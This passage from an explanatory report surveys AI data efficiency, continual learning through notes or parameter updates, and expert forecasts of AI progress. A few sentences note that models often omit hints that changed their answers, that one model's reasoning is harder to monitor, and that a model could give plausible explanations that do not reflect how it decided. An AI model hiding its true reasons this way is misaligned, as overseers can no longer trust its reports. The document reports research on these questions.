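Synthetic data can also hide how much data a model has used. When a small model learns from a few billion tokens written by a large one, it also benefits from the trillions of tokens the large one trained on. This is useful for making a cheap model, but comparisons with how much data a child needs should include both sets of tokens.

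### How long would it take to close the gap?

The 12.9-fold saving from *q0* is a reasonable starting point for an estimate. If it applied in full to leading models, it would reduce a 50,000-fold gap to about 3,900-fold, and a 500,000-fold gap to about 39,000-fold. The time needed for the rest depends on which rate of progress continues:

| Measured progress | Time to close the smaller gap | Time to close the larger gap |
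|---|---|---|
| Slowrun, February to April 2026: about fivefold in eight weeks | 10 months | 1 year |
| Atari games, 2015 to 2021: 500-fold in just under seven years | 9 years | 11 to 12 years |
| Slowrun, April to June 2026: about 7% in two months | 19 years | 24 years |

The Slowrun rates are rough. The table in *q0* converts certain losses into equivalent amounts of data, and extending it to Slowrun's first entry implies a data efficiency gain of between two and three times in February. The gain for the April record was about 12 times.

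The first rate clearly won't last, because it comes from a new contest in which people quickly applied techniques other researchers already knew. The last may be too pessimistic, since two months is a short period and ideas may arrive unevenly. The Atari rate covers a longer period, but it comes from a different kind of learning and starts with a program that nobody had designed to learn quickly. At that rate, models could match people's data efficiency between about 2035 and 2038. To close even the smaller gap by the end of 2030, researchers would have to improve data efficiency more than sixfold every year.

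All of these estimates depend on researchers continuing to find new savings. Each existing technique has a limit. Kim and colleagues estimated that theirs would reduce the data needed by at most about a factor of five, even with infinite computation, and most estimates of the saving from larger models are below tenfold. Another thousandfold or so would have to come from methods that don't exist yet, and past rates are a poor guide to when someone will invent them.

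The savings may also shrink in larger models. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that the savings would stay about the same as the amount of data grows, but their largest dataset contained 1.6 billion tokens, and one with 10 trillion would be more than 6,000 times larger. Training time could become the obstacle even where the methods still work, since Min estimates that a single run would take 20 years.

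Researchers can avoid some of this extrapolation by testing models that have had no more text than a person. The models in *q0* were trained on 100 million tokens, less than a young adult has heard and read. Even the best group answered only 49% of the questions correctly on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice school science questions unrelated to Chollet's puzzles. Guessing on ARC-Easy would score about 25%. The ordinary group of eight models scored 48%, a difference within the margin of error.

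## Can a system keep what it learns on the job?

An employee who spends a week learning how an office works still knows it the following Monday. A language model can learn the same things in its context window, often from a few examples, but its parameters stay fixed, so it loses whatever leaves the window. Continual learning means learning new things after deployment and keeping them, without losing older knowledge. It requires both good use of context and data efficiency, since a model that learns a task from ten examples isn't very efficient if it needs the same ten again every day.

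Saved notes make up for some of this, and in one recent test the best models improved with practice more than the average student did. But systems can also lose information from their notes, and the evidence that changing the parameters works better comes from a small model.

### Catastrophic forgetting

The obvious solution is to keep training the model while it works, but each parameter contributes to many abilities, so training on a new task can ruin the model's performance on an old one. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) traces work on it back to 1989.

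Suppose a program estimates how many minutes a warehouse needs to pack an order:

time = *a* × (number of boxes) + *b* × (number of fragile items)

Both parameters start at zero.

1. In the first task, every order has one box and one fragile item and takes 10 minutes. The two parameters contribute equally to the error, so training raises them equally, to *a* = 5 and *b* = 5. The estimate is now correct.
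2. In the second task, every order has one box and nothing fragile, and takes 2 minutes. The program estimates 5, so training lowers *a* to 2. It leaves *b* alone, because *b* had no effect on the estimate.
3. An order of the first kind arrives again. The program estimates 2 + 5 = 7 minutes, although it used to get this right.

The program could have fit both tasks perfectly with *a* = 2 and *b* = 8, but no example in the second task would raise *b*. If the engineers alternate between old and new orders, the estimate for the old kind climbs from 7 to 8.5, then 9.25, and approaches 10. This method, called replay, works well, but someone has to store the old examples, and training takes longer with each new task.

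Engineers can instead discourage changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier tasks, but this leaves the model less freedom to learn new tasks. They can also freeze the old parameters and add new ones for each task, though the model then keeps growing. Systems tend to forget when they change easily and to learn slowly when they protect what they know, a tradeoff researchers call the stability-plasticity dilemma.

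### DARPA's Lifelong Learning Machines

In 2017, DARPA announced Lifelong Learning Machines, a programme on this problem. Highnam told the US Senate that it aimed to let machines "learn while doing without catastrophic forgetting".

The programme was to last four years. According to DARPA, some teams would study how living things learn, while others would build systems that applied past experience to new situations. DARPA also wanted ways to monitor these systems, limit how far they could adapt and intervene if necessary, since a system that keeps learning may learn something its owners don't want.

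*A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (Baker, New and colleagues, 2023) describes how to evaluate the five systems the teams produced. The systems searched buildings, flew drones, drove cars and motorcycles, explored an open world and played the strategy game StarCraft 2, all in simulation. To count as a lifelong learner, a system had to keep learning from a changing series of tasks, use earlier tasks to do better on later ones, and go on doing so indefinitely with limited memory and time.

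One of the measures compares a system's progress on a task with that of a program trained on that task alone. A score above one means that the lifelong learner learned faster or performed better in the end. Baker and colleagues found that such measures exposed the trade-off between stability and plasticity, and they proposed a second trade-off between learning from few examples and learning robustly. They did not try to pick a best system, because each team worked in its own domain. These measures are arguably the programme's most reusable result, since none of the five domains resembles the work that people now give to language models.

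### Notes can be forgotten too

Most developers of language models avoid catastrophic forgetting by leaving the parameters unchanged and having the harness save notes. These may be the full record, a summary of the lessons, or a large collection from which the harness retrieves the notes that seem most relevant. Notes take effect immediately, and a person can read and correct them.

Lessons from different tasks can still interfere with one another. In *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.6 Flash several series of tasks, each with 50 of one kind followed by 50 of another. In one series, the first 50 requests left out necessary details, so the model had to learn to ask for them. The next 50 were complete, and the model lost credit for asking unnecessary questions.

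GEPA, a method that keeps rewriting a single page of advice, raised accuracy on the incomplete requests by 15.5 percentage points during the first block, but only 2.5 points of that gain remained after the second. The advice had changed from asking questions to acting at once, and the share of incomplete requests on which the model asked for details fell from 29.8% to 11.2%. Both kinds of task depended on the same page, and advice from the second kind replaced advice from the first, much as happened to the parameter *a* in the warehouse.

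Keeping separate notes avoids the overwriting, but the system then has to find the right note. Another method, ReasoningBank, stored a lesson after each task and retrieved the one whose original request looked most similar. Complete and incomplete requests use nearly the same words, so by the end the model received a lesson from the wrong kind of task in 52% of the incomplete cases. The method's gain on incomplete requests shrank from 12.5 points to 4.5. When the tasks came from clearly different fields, retrieval caused no forgetting.

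Across four series of tasks, the model still finished better than it started, by an average of 3.7 points with GEPA and 2.5 with ReasoningBank.

### How much does experience help?

A high score on a series of tasks doesn't show that a system has learned anything, because it may have been good at them from the start. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore ran each system twice, with and without its memory of earlier tasks. (Their benchmark is unrelated to CL-bench.) They calculated the gain as

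(score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If a system scores 20 without memory and 40 with it, out of 100, it has achieved 25% of the possible improvement.

In one of the six fields, the system answers 40 questions about a database with obscure labels. A column called "vrf", for instance, records whether a purchase was verified. Some prices are in cents and others in dollars. A system that learns these details early needs fewer searches later. Halfway through the questions, the database changes and some of what the system has learned becomes wrong.

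Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained the most, 25.4%, with the whole history in its context window. It gained 18.2% when it kept a notepad instead. ACE, the most expensive memory system, cost about twice as much as Sonnet with the full history. GPT-5.4 gained 8.6% with ACE and 20.1% with a full history. Systems often retained early mistakes even after feedback showed they were wrong. These models date from the first months of 2026, and newer ones may do better.

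For *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 text games with hidden and often absurd rules, then tested people and some of those newer models on them. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted and hard work doesn't, so knowledge of real offices is no use. Models played each game five or ten times in a row, and 21 to 30 college students tried each game. The table gives scores on a common scale, and the last column compares the later rounds with the earlier ones.

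| Player | Best round | Average round | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best student on each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 with Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | +27.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra with OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 with EvoTest | 66.1 | 51.3 | +9.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 without memory | 53.4 | 36.6 | −5.1 |
| Average student | 43.6 | 31.2 | +10.4 |

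Li and colleagues emphasise that the best people beat every model, but their score for the best people combines the winners of 20 separate contests, chosen after the results were in, while each model's score is an average of three attempts. The leading models did far better than the average student and improved more than twice as much. That comparison favours the models, because Claude Code and OpenCode let them write programs and save files, whereas the students couldn't use code. Some students also seem to have stopped experimenting early.

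This result is a marked change from *How Far Can LLMs Improve from Experience?* (2025), in which eight students played 20 rounds of Twenty Questions and all improved more over the rounds than the best model, a version of Claude. The games differ too much to calculate a rate of progress from the two results.

The row without memory shows that Opus 5 needed to remember earlier rounds to improve. EvoTest, which rewrites the model's instructions after each round, raised the model's best score by about 13 points. The further gain with Claude Code can't be due to memory alone, because that harness also lets the model do calculations and check its plans.

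Putting the full record of earlier rounds into the context window also raised Opus 5's cost per round from $0.80 to $3.09. Summaries are shorter but can mislead. After one combination of ingredients failed in a game about making gems, EvoTest wrote a rule against many others, including one that would have worked. With a full record, the model could have noticed how little evidence there was for the rule.

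Some models also learned the wrong thing from success. When the characters or layout changed between rounds but the rules didn't, Claude Sonnet 5 improved less than half as fast, partly because it kept testing each new character from scratch. Opus 5's improvement slowed only slightly.

### Updating the parameters

A model can also learn on the job by changing some of its parameters. Test-time training does this for ARC puzzles, but the system then discards the changes, which continual learning requires it to keep.

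*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) compared this approach with notes on the same tasks. Each of 25 kinds of ARC puzzle came back eight times with a new grid, often after a long gap. A system was penalised for requesting worked examples, for wrong answers and, most heavily, for failing a puzzle. A system that had learned a puzzle's rule could solve the next version without penalty. Afterwards, the researchers stopped all learning and tested the system on new versions of the same puzzles and on 100 unfamiliar ones.

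Most of the runs used Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model. To train it, a stronger model generated examples of what it would have done in situations Qwen had reached. Training adjusted a small set of added parameters and left the original ones fixed. The table shows the share of Qwen's costs saved compared with a run of the same method that kept nothing.

| What the system kept | Saving on familiar puzzles | Saving on unfamiliar puzzles |
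|---|---|---|
| Qwen's own notes | −1% | −1% |
| Every worked example it had paid for | 37% | −1% |
| A program for each puzzle | 65% | 3% |
| Changes to its parameters | 57% | 29% |

Storing a program for each puzzle was the best way to remember old puzzles, but only training made Qwen significantly better at new ones. Notes could in principle have helped with new puzzles, because all the puzzles use the same basic operations. But even the stronger model, with expert instructions on what to store, made no measurable saving on unfamiliar puzzles.

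Part of Qwen's improvement came from learning to use its software harness. Before training, it solved 18 of the unfamiliar puzzles with the harness and 31 without it. After training, it solved 47 to 52 with the harness, more than it had first solved without it, so it had evidently learned something about the puzzles too.

The result is less encouraging for a system that has to learn by itself. Qwen had a better model to copy, and that model was following expert instructions. Lenton and colleagues also tried training without a teacher, using only rewards or Qwen's own answers, but that didn't work. A leading model in a new job often has no stronger model to imitate. The test also used only ARC puzzles, so it doesn't show whether the training damaged Qwen's other abilities.

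That risk is one reason companies don't routinely train a model on each day's work. Chen and colleagues point out that fine-tuning on a few recent interactions tends to erode a model's general abilities, and that retraining after every session would be far too expensive. Keeping the changes in a small added set of parameters reduces the cost and lets engineers remove them if something goes wrong. But the changes can affect every answer while they are in use, so a company would have to keep retesting its model as it changed.

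### Parts that learn at different speeds

Notes can change every minute, while parameters normally don't change at all after training. In 2025 Google researchers proposed nested learning, which fills in the range between these extremes by updating some parts of the network very often, others less often and others rarely. A fast part might hold the name of today's customer. If the same kind of complaint came up for months, slower parts would gradually absorb the pattern. Many neuroscientists think human memory works similarly, with new memories forming quickly and becoming part of long-term knowledge over time.

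This could reduce forgetting, because one unusual day would barely affect the slow parts. The dilemma remains, though, since the slow parts still share parameters between tasks and the system needs some way to tell a lasting pattern from a passing one. Developers also have to build the idea into the network, which makes it harder to adopt than a notepad. Google tested it in a model called Hope and reported good results in predicting text and finding facts in long documents, but a system could do both well and still lose a skill over months of work. None of the other tests described here included a model of this kind.

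### Are notes enough for most work?

The case for notes is that much of what people learn in a job is facts and rules that are easy to write down, such as who approves an invoice or which format a client prefers. At Patel's estimate of 2,000 words an hour, a person takes in about 80,000 words in a working week, so a million-token context window could hold about two months' worth. Keeping the full history also did at least as well as most memory systems in Continual Learning Bench.

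But models often misuse what is in the window, as they did in CL-bench. *Continual Learning Exam* tested them on 120 longer, realistic projects of five assignments each. In one, a chip company compares two versions of a processor design, diagnoses a fault, repairs it, checks the design's security and tells customers about errors in chips already sold. Later assignments depend on earlier findings. The best system, Claude Opus 5 with Claude Code, completed 47.7% of the assignments and 23.3% of the projects, even with feedback and a second attempt.

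Those figures understate the system's ability, because one failure ends the project and every later assignment counts as failed. A system that passed three-quarters of the assignments it reached would complete only about 46% of all assignments and 24% of projects. The system also wasn't compared with one without memory, so the failures may be due more to the difficulty of the work than to forgetting.

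The case against notes is that they can record information but not skill. A violinist can't write instructions that would let a beginner play a concerto the next day, and an experienced nurse may notice that a patient is getting worse before being able to say why. Qwen's results fit this argument, because its notes could record how to solve one puzzle but didn't make it better at solving puzzles.

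Some skill can be written down, though. In one of Li and colleagues' games, Opus 5 had to assign hotel guests to rooms that were safe for them. It knew the rules but filled the rooms greedily and left a later guest with nowhere to stay. In the next round, it kept rooms free for the guests with the fewest options. Its planning improved without any change to its parameters. Opus 5 could presumably plan ahead already, so it only had to learn that this game required it. The same experience might have done little for a model that planned badly.

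Notes are therefore probably enough when a job mostly combines general abilities the model already has with local facts and procedures. This describes a lot of office work, and will describe more as models improve. When a job requires an ability the model lacks, notes are much less likely to be enough, and someone has to train the model.

A developer can collect what many copies of a model have experienced and use it to train the next version, rather than training overnight as a person does. Every user then gets the new skill. Lenton and colleagues found some support for learning from several people at once. When Qwen trained on the puzzles of two users instead of one, its saving on unfamiliar puzzles rose from 29% to 40%, but training on four users' puzzles brought no further improvement. A company that did this with real work would also have to make sure that what the model learned from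 one customer didn't reach another.

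## What did forecasters predict, and how have they done?

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has run four large surveys asking AI researchers when machines will have some of these abilities. Forecasters have greatly underestimated the speed of progress in mathematics and computer security. They don't seem to have underestimated progress in learning from little data, and their low expectations of machines' explanations have held up so far.

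### How AI Impacts gets its dates

AI Impacts surveys people who have recently published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports on the 2022 survey, which had 738 respondents, and the 2023 survey, which had 2,778. A fourth survey went out in December 2024, but the results didn't appear until September 2026. It had 1,580 respondents, according to Portfolio's Hungarian-language article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), which adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

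AI Impacts asks when each task will be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. This makes a forecast hard to prove wrong, because a task may be feasible even if nobody has tried it. For example, a laboratory could perhaps build a program that masters the board game Go after playing only as many games as a person would, but no laboratory has much reason to spend a year on it.

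In 2023 each respondent considered four of 39 tasks, so each date comes from about 250 people. Grace and colleagues calculated it in four steps:

1. A respondent gives three pairs of a time and a probability, such as 10% within two years, 50% within six and 90% within twenty.
2. The researchers fit a smooth curve to the three points, so that they have a probability for every year.
3. They average the curves of everyone who considered that task.
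4. The year in which the average curve reaches 50% is the survey's date.

Every curve starts at zero on the day of the survey, so even a task that machines can already do gets a date in the future. AI Impacts kept all the tasks from 2016 on its list, whether or not machines had done them since. In October 2023 it was still asking when a machine would write a simple program to sort a list, which ChatGPT could already do. This may partly explain why, when Grace and colleagues compared 18 of the tasks with the 2016 survey, the predicted dates for 15 had moved later, despite seven years of rapid progress.

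### Six milestones

Six of the tasks relate directly to DARPA's three complaints. In 2023 respondents gave all six at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. The 2016 dates in the table come from the paper on the first survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018), and are rounded to the nearest year. The number in brackets is the task's rank among the 39, from soonest to latest.

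| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2023 survey | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outscore novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes of play | 2023 | by 2028 (17th) | Not shown, since the best-known results took two hours of play |
| Recognise an object in real scenes after seeing one labelled picture | 2025 | by 2033 (21st) | Probably feasible, but no decisive test |
| Match a novice at a randomly chosen computer game within ten minutes | 2028 | by 2033 (25th) | Shown for simple puzzle games |
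| Translate a newly discovered language from one bilingual document | 2033 | by 2033 (27th) | Partly shown |
| Explain a machine's moves in any computer game to a layman | 2026 | by 2033 (28th) | No proper test |
| Beat the best Go players after only as many games as they have played | 2034 | by 2033 (32nd) | Not shown |

The release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys did little to change these dates. In 2023, respondents who estimated years for given probabilities expected all six tasks 1.2 to 2.5 years sooner than in 2022, but each difference was small enough to be due to chance.

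**A new computer game.** Models have come closest to a clear success here. GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline on nearly every level of ARC-AGI-3, whose games typically take a person about eight minutes. It had presumably practised on other games, but the milestone allows that. But the milestone covers any game, "including difficult ones", and most computer games don't wait for the player. A model that thinks for a minute before each move would do badly in a racing game. If the ARC games count, success came about two years before the date forecast in 2016.

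**Atari.** The 2016 date has passed without a clear success. The milestone allows twenty minutes of practice, a sixth of what EfficientZero and BBF had when they matched people. But the human scores in the usual Atari test come from a professional games tester, and the milestone requires a program to beat only novices. A program that matches a professional after two hours might well beat a novice much sooner. Large language models don't settle the matter, because the milestone rules out knowledge of the particular games, and their training data includes guides to most of them.

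**Go.** AI Impacts told respondents that AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had probably played 100 million games against itself, 2,000 times the 50,000 that Lee had probably played. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero trained on 4.9 million games and surpassed the version that had beaten Lee, which cut the gap to about a hundredfold. Since then, Go researchers have mostly tried to save computation or improve play, neither of which requires limiting training to 50,000 games.

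**A new language.** In 2024 Google gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a grammar book, a word list and several hundred translated sentences in Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model then translated English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same material. The milestone is harder because the system gets only a bilingual text and has to match a team of experts. But Aycock and colleagues later found that almost all the benefit of the book came from its translated sentences, not its explanations of grammar, so the experiment is closer to the milestone than it first appears.

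In AI Impacts' example of recognizing an object after seeing it once, a system gets one labelled picture of a platypus and then has to find platypuses in nature photographs as well as a person can. That was a reasonable test in 2016, but current models have been trained on thousands of platypus pictures. A fair test would now need objects that are new to the model, shown at different angles and partly hidden, and people would have to take it too.

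The full description requires an explanation of a machine's moves "that feels concise and complete to a layman". A language model could probably satisfy many laymen with a plausible explanation that didn't reflect how the machine chose its moves, so a machine could pass this test without solving DARPA's problem.

The survey also included a harder test of whether a system can work out its surroundings. The system explores a virtual world, for example by experimenting with a ball, and then has to write down the equations that govern that world. The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives a date 12 years away, or about 2035. Claude Opus 5 has already worked out equations for reflections in one of the ARC games. But GPT-5.1 failed most of the CL-bench tasks based on experimental data, so it is too early to say this milestone has been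 met.

### Will users know a system's "true reasons"?

The 2023 survey had a better question about explanation, one very close to what DARPA wanted. AI Impacts asked whether users of typical state-of-the-art systems in 2028 would be able to know "the true reasons for systems making a particular choice". It defined this as the AI correctly explaining its internal decision-making in a way people can understand, whether or not the decision is right.

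Of the 912 people who answered, only 20% thought it more likely than not:

| Answer | Probability it stands for | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | under 10% | 26% |
| Unlikely | 10–40% | 35% |
| Even odds | 40–60% | 20% |
| Likely | 60–90% | 15% |
| Very likely | over 90% | 5% |

The median answer in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) was "unlikely". The 5% figure that readers may come across is the share who answered "very likely", and it leaves out the 15% who answered "likely". The survey page also prints 5% next to "very unlikely", which must be a mistake because the shares then add up to only 80%. With 26% instead, they add up to 101%, which rounding can produce.

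A forecast of "unlikely" still left a substantial chance of success. If everyone in each group meant the middle of its range, the average probability was about 36%, so success in 2028 wouldn't show that the forecasters had been badly wrong.

They also expected the problem to last. Another group considered whether at least some state-of-the-art systems in 2043 could "be trusted to accurately explain their actions", and their median answer was "even chance". That was only one category higher, even though developers would have 15 more years and only some leading systems, not typical ones, would have to succeed. Grace and colleagues also found that 81% considered it likely or very likely that some systems in 2043 would be able to talk like a human expert on most topics. Most respondents evidently expected machines to talk like experts well before they could be trusted to explain their own actions.

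Events since 2023 mostly support them. Models often don't mention a hint that changed their answer, and Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Research on training models to describe themselves may still change this, and Amodei's target date for interpretability is 2027. But a method that works in a laboratory would also have to reach ordinary users by 2028, since the question was about what users could know.

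### Metaculus and general AI

Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from members of the public. In its two best-known questions about general AI, people forecast when a single system will pass a set of tests. The conditions are specific, so readers can check how far they involve learning from little data or giving explanations.

The easier question is about a "weakly general" system, which has to do four things:

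- pass a Turing test of a fairly undemanding kind
- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, such as WinoGrande
- beat three-quarters of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten SAT papers
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

The last two conditions limit the training data. The hundred hours allowed for *Montezuma's Revenge* is far more than the 20 minutes in the AI Impacts survey, though the game is much harder than most Atari games. Models passed the level of mathematics in the SAT condition long ago, but they trained on much of the web, which contains far more than ten SAT papers. To meet the condition, a company would have to remove the papers from a capable model's training data and persuade people that it had done so. The forecast may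 therefore depend as much on whether a company tries this as on what models can do.

The harder question has another four conditions. A system has to pass a two-hour Turing test against examiners who are trying to expose it as a machine, use a suitable robot body to assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, do well in every subject of the MMLU exam, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt. None of these conditions limits how much data the system may use. An examiner in the Turing test might detect slow learning by teaching the system an invented game and seeing whether it improved, but nothing requires examiners to do this.

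In both questions, the system must be able to explain its reasoning on a problem when asked. Metaculus says this requirement is meant to rule out a bundle of separate programs, not to test introspection, so a plausible explanation would be enough. We couldn't use either question to determine whether anyone had overcome DARPA's second weakness.

In July 2026 Metaculus listed median dates of August 2028 for the weakly general system and October 2032 for the general one. Grace and colleagues quote earlier medians of 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025, apparently for the harder question. If so, the median moved eight years earlier in about two years and has since moved about a year later, although models improved rapidly over that time. One possible reason is the model car task, which requires a dexterous robot and so may delay the date for the whole question.

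### The same event in 17 years or 34

Other forecasts of general AI give very different dates:

| Forecasters | Event | Asked in | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | A single system passes the harder set of tests | July 2026 | 2032 |
| AI Impacts survey | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | December 2024 | 2042 |
| AI Impacts survey | Machines could take over every occupation | December 2024 | 2098 |
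| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI outdoes nearly all professionals in non-physical occupations | April–May 2026 | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | April–May 2026 | 2050 |

The last two rows come from a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and others, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Superforecasters are people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting contests. The dates assume that this kind of AI arrives before 2100, which the panel gave a median probability of 80%. Taken together, the experts' answers imply only about a 40% chance that it arrives by 2050, so the date by which they would give it a 50% chance is after 2050.

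Some of the disagreement comes from differing definitions. A system could outperform a lawyer and an accountant without being able to assemble a model car. But the wording of a question can also change forecasts a lot, even when the event is the same.

AI Impacts tested this by dividing its respondents at random. Half were given three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimated how many years it would take to reach each. The other half were given three periods (10, 20 and 40 years) and estimated the probability for each. Both groups were predicting when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2023, the group that estimated years gave a 50% chance by 2040, 17 years away. The group that estimated probabilities gave a 50% chance by 2057, 34 years away. AI Impacts combined the two groups to arrive at 2047.

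Nobody knows which version is more accurate. The numbers in a question may influence people's answers, so mentioning 40 years could make a long wait seem reasonable. Whatever the reason, many respondents can't have had a firm date in mind before they saw the question. Only 7.6% said they had previously thought "a great deal" about when such machines would arrive.

The difference between tasks and occupations is even larger. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task better should be able to take over every occupation. Yet respondents have consistently put the automation of all occupations several decades later:

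| Survey | Every task, 10% chance | Every task, 50% chance | Every occupation, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | – | 2042 | 2098 |

Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of difficulties that the phrase "every task" doesn't bring to mind. They may also have considered when employers would adopt the machines, though AI Impacts told them not to.

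These effects make any single date unreliable, but they matter less for changes over time, because AI Impacts asked nearly the same questions in each survey. Respondents clearly came to expect general AI sooner between 2022 and 2023. Even the slower group in 2023 expected a wait shorter than the 37 years the two groups combined had expected in 2022.

Grace and colleagues also made an estimate without asking anyone to predict the future. They asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their field had covered since they joined it, then assumed progress would continue at the same rate. The median field would reach human level in 19 years, or about 2042. That is probably too late, because 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field, and the method ignores any acceleration. But the estimate relies on researchers' judgment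 of how far their field still has to go, which is particularly difficult to assess if the last part requires a new idea.

### Forecasts that came true early

The best evidence about accuracy comes from predictions with a definite outcome. In 2016 respondents expected a machine to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for undergraduates, in about 2050. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 competition, where the best student had scored 90. The score deserves some caution because the company tested its own model on problems that were already public, but the prediction was still wrong by about 25 years.

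The Forecasting Research Institute has found the same kind of error. In its 2022 tournament, domain experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035. OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported gold-medal scores in July 2025. The institute's monthly panel seems to make the same error, even though it started later and had more recent progress to go on. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the institute concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

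The surveys' history also suggests this. Sound forecasts should move later about as often as they move earlier, because forecasters who expect to revise a date in one direction should do so immediately. AI Impacts' forecast date for machines that do every task better than people has moved earlier with each new survey, by one year, then 13, then five. Together with the mathematics results, these three changes make a bias likely, though they don't prove it.

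Forecasters seem to have underestimated what machines would do with text and symbols but overestimated what they would do in physical tasks. In 2016 they expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee by about 2022. When AI Impacts asked again in 2023, respondents still thought this was years away. They also gave later dates than the 2016 respondents for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons and shop assistants.

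### Have forecasters been too slow about these weaknesses?

Forecasters have probably been too pessimistic about machine learning's ability to adapt to unfamiliar situations. Astra's results on new games came earlier than the 2016 survey predicted, at least for simple games. Even ARC Prize, which had much better information, considered such efficient adaptation out of reach six months before Astra's launch.

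Data efficiency, by contrast, seems to have progressed more slowly than forecasters expected. The 2023 respondents thought a machine would beat the best Go players, after training on only as many games as those players had played, slightly before one could find and fix a security flaw in widely used open-source software without help. Less than two years later, in August 2025, the finalists' systems in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge found 18 real flaws in such software and produced 11 patches, but nobody has demonstrated the Go result. Of the six milestones, the 2016 respondents expected the Atari one first, in 2023, and nobody has clearly demonstrated that either.

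Companies have strong reasons to build systems that repair software and hardly any to build ones that play Go with less practice, which must explain part of this. Another reason is that the Go and Atari milestones limit how much data a system can use. Developers made much of their progress in mathematics and programming by having models attempt enormous numbers of problems that a computer could check. Forecasters underestimated how much companies would spend on this and how well it would work. The same spending helps much less when a milestone limits the number of attempts.

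Explanation faces a similar obstacle. A computer can check whether a proof is valid, but it can't yet check most explanations against what happened inside the model, so developers have no easy way to reward accurate ones. Respondents in 2023 expected little progress by 2028, and nothing so far suggests they were too pessimistic.

Correcting other forecasts for the error on the Putnam therefore makes most sense for abilities that developers can train and score automatically, including some kinds of adaptation. The error does not justify moving every other date 25 years earlier. For data efficiency and explanation, there are too few clear outcomes to say which way forecasters tend to err.

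Their record on data efficiency also comes from a period when web text was plentiful and few people were trying to use less of it. More people have begun to work on this, as the Q Labs contest shows, so forecasts that assume the earlier level of effort could underestimate how fast progress will be.

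## Why do experts disagree about how long the rest will take?

Researchers who have seen the same results disagree about when machines will learn as well as people, and their forecasts range from 2027 to the mid-2040s. They mostly agree about what today's models lack. Some think more of the same training will supply it, some think it will take a new discovery, and some think companies can manage without it. But their dates depend most on how soon they expect AI systems to take over AI research.

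### More scale and better training

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks developers already have the methods they need. In Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, he argues that they will get something indistinguishable from human continual learning "for free" if they keep scaling up their systems.

This assumes that the remaining weaknesses are a matter of degree. *Perspectives on continual learning*, a collection of forecasts and survey answers, includes an argument for that assumption. People learn on the job mainly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting. Reinforcement learning can train a model in much the same way, but the model judges its own work less reliably than people do and learns less from each correction. Both abilities have been improving, so they may keep improving until they are good enough.

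Supporters can point to Winograd schemas and ARC-AGI, which models failed for years and then mastered, and to examples from ordinary work. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, became more optimistic about continual learning in February 2026 after using new coding models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Before starting a complex project, Opus would look through his earlier ones. It might find that he had run into trouble two months before because a dataset needed an extra preparation step, and allow for that step this time. An engineer picks up this kind of knowledge over weeks or months, and the model gained it without any change to its parameters.

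The technical obstacles may also be less serious than they look. Infinite Faculty's *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that catastrophic forgetting may not be a fundamental problem. A related problem is loss of plasticity, in which a network that has already learned a lot gets worse at learning new tasks. Common techniques such as weight decay can substantially reduce it.

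But Lambert himself writes in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* that once researchers see that current techniques can make progress on a test, they focus intensely on it. A rapid rise in scores therefore shows what companies can do when they target a task, but it doesn't show that the same training would have prepared the model for a task nobody had targeted.

The hidden games in ARC-AGI-3 partly answer this. Notes also have a practical advantage over deeper kinds of learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that developers replace their models every few months, so a company that had trained its own knowledge into one model would have to do it again with the next. A company can give its notes to the new model straight away.

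### Waiting for new ideas

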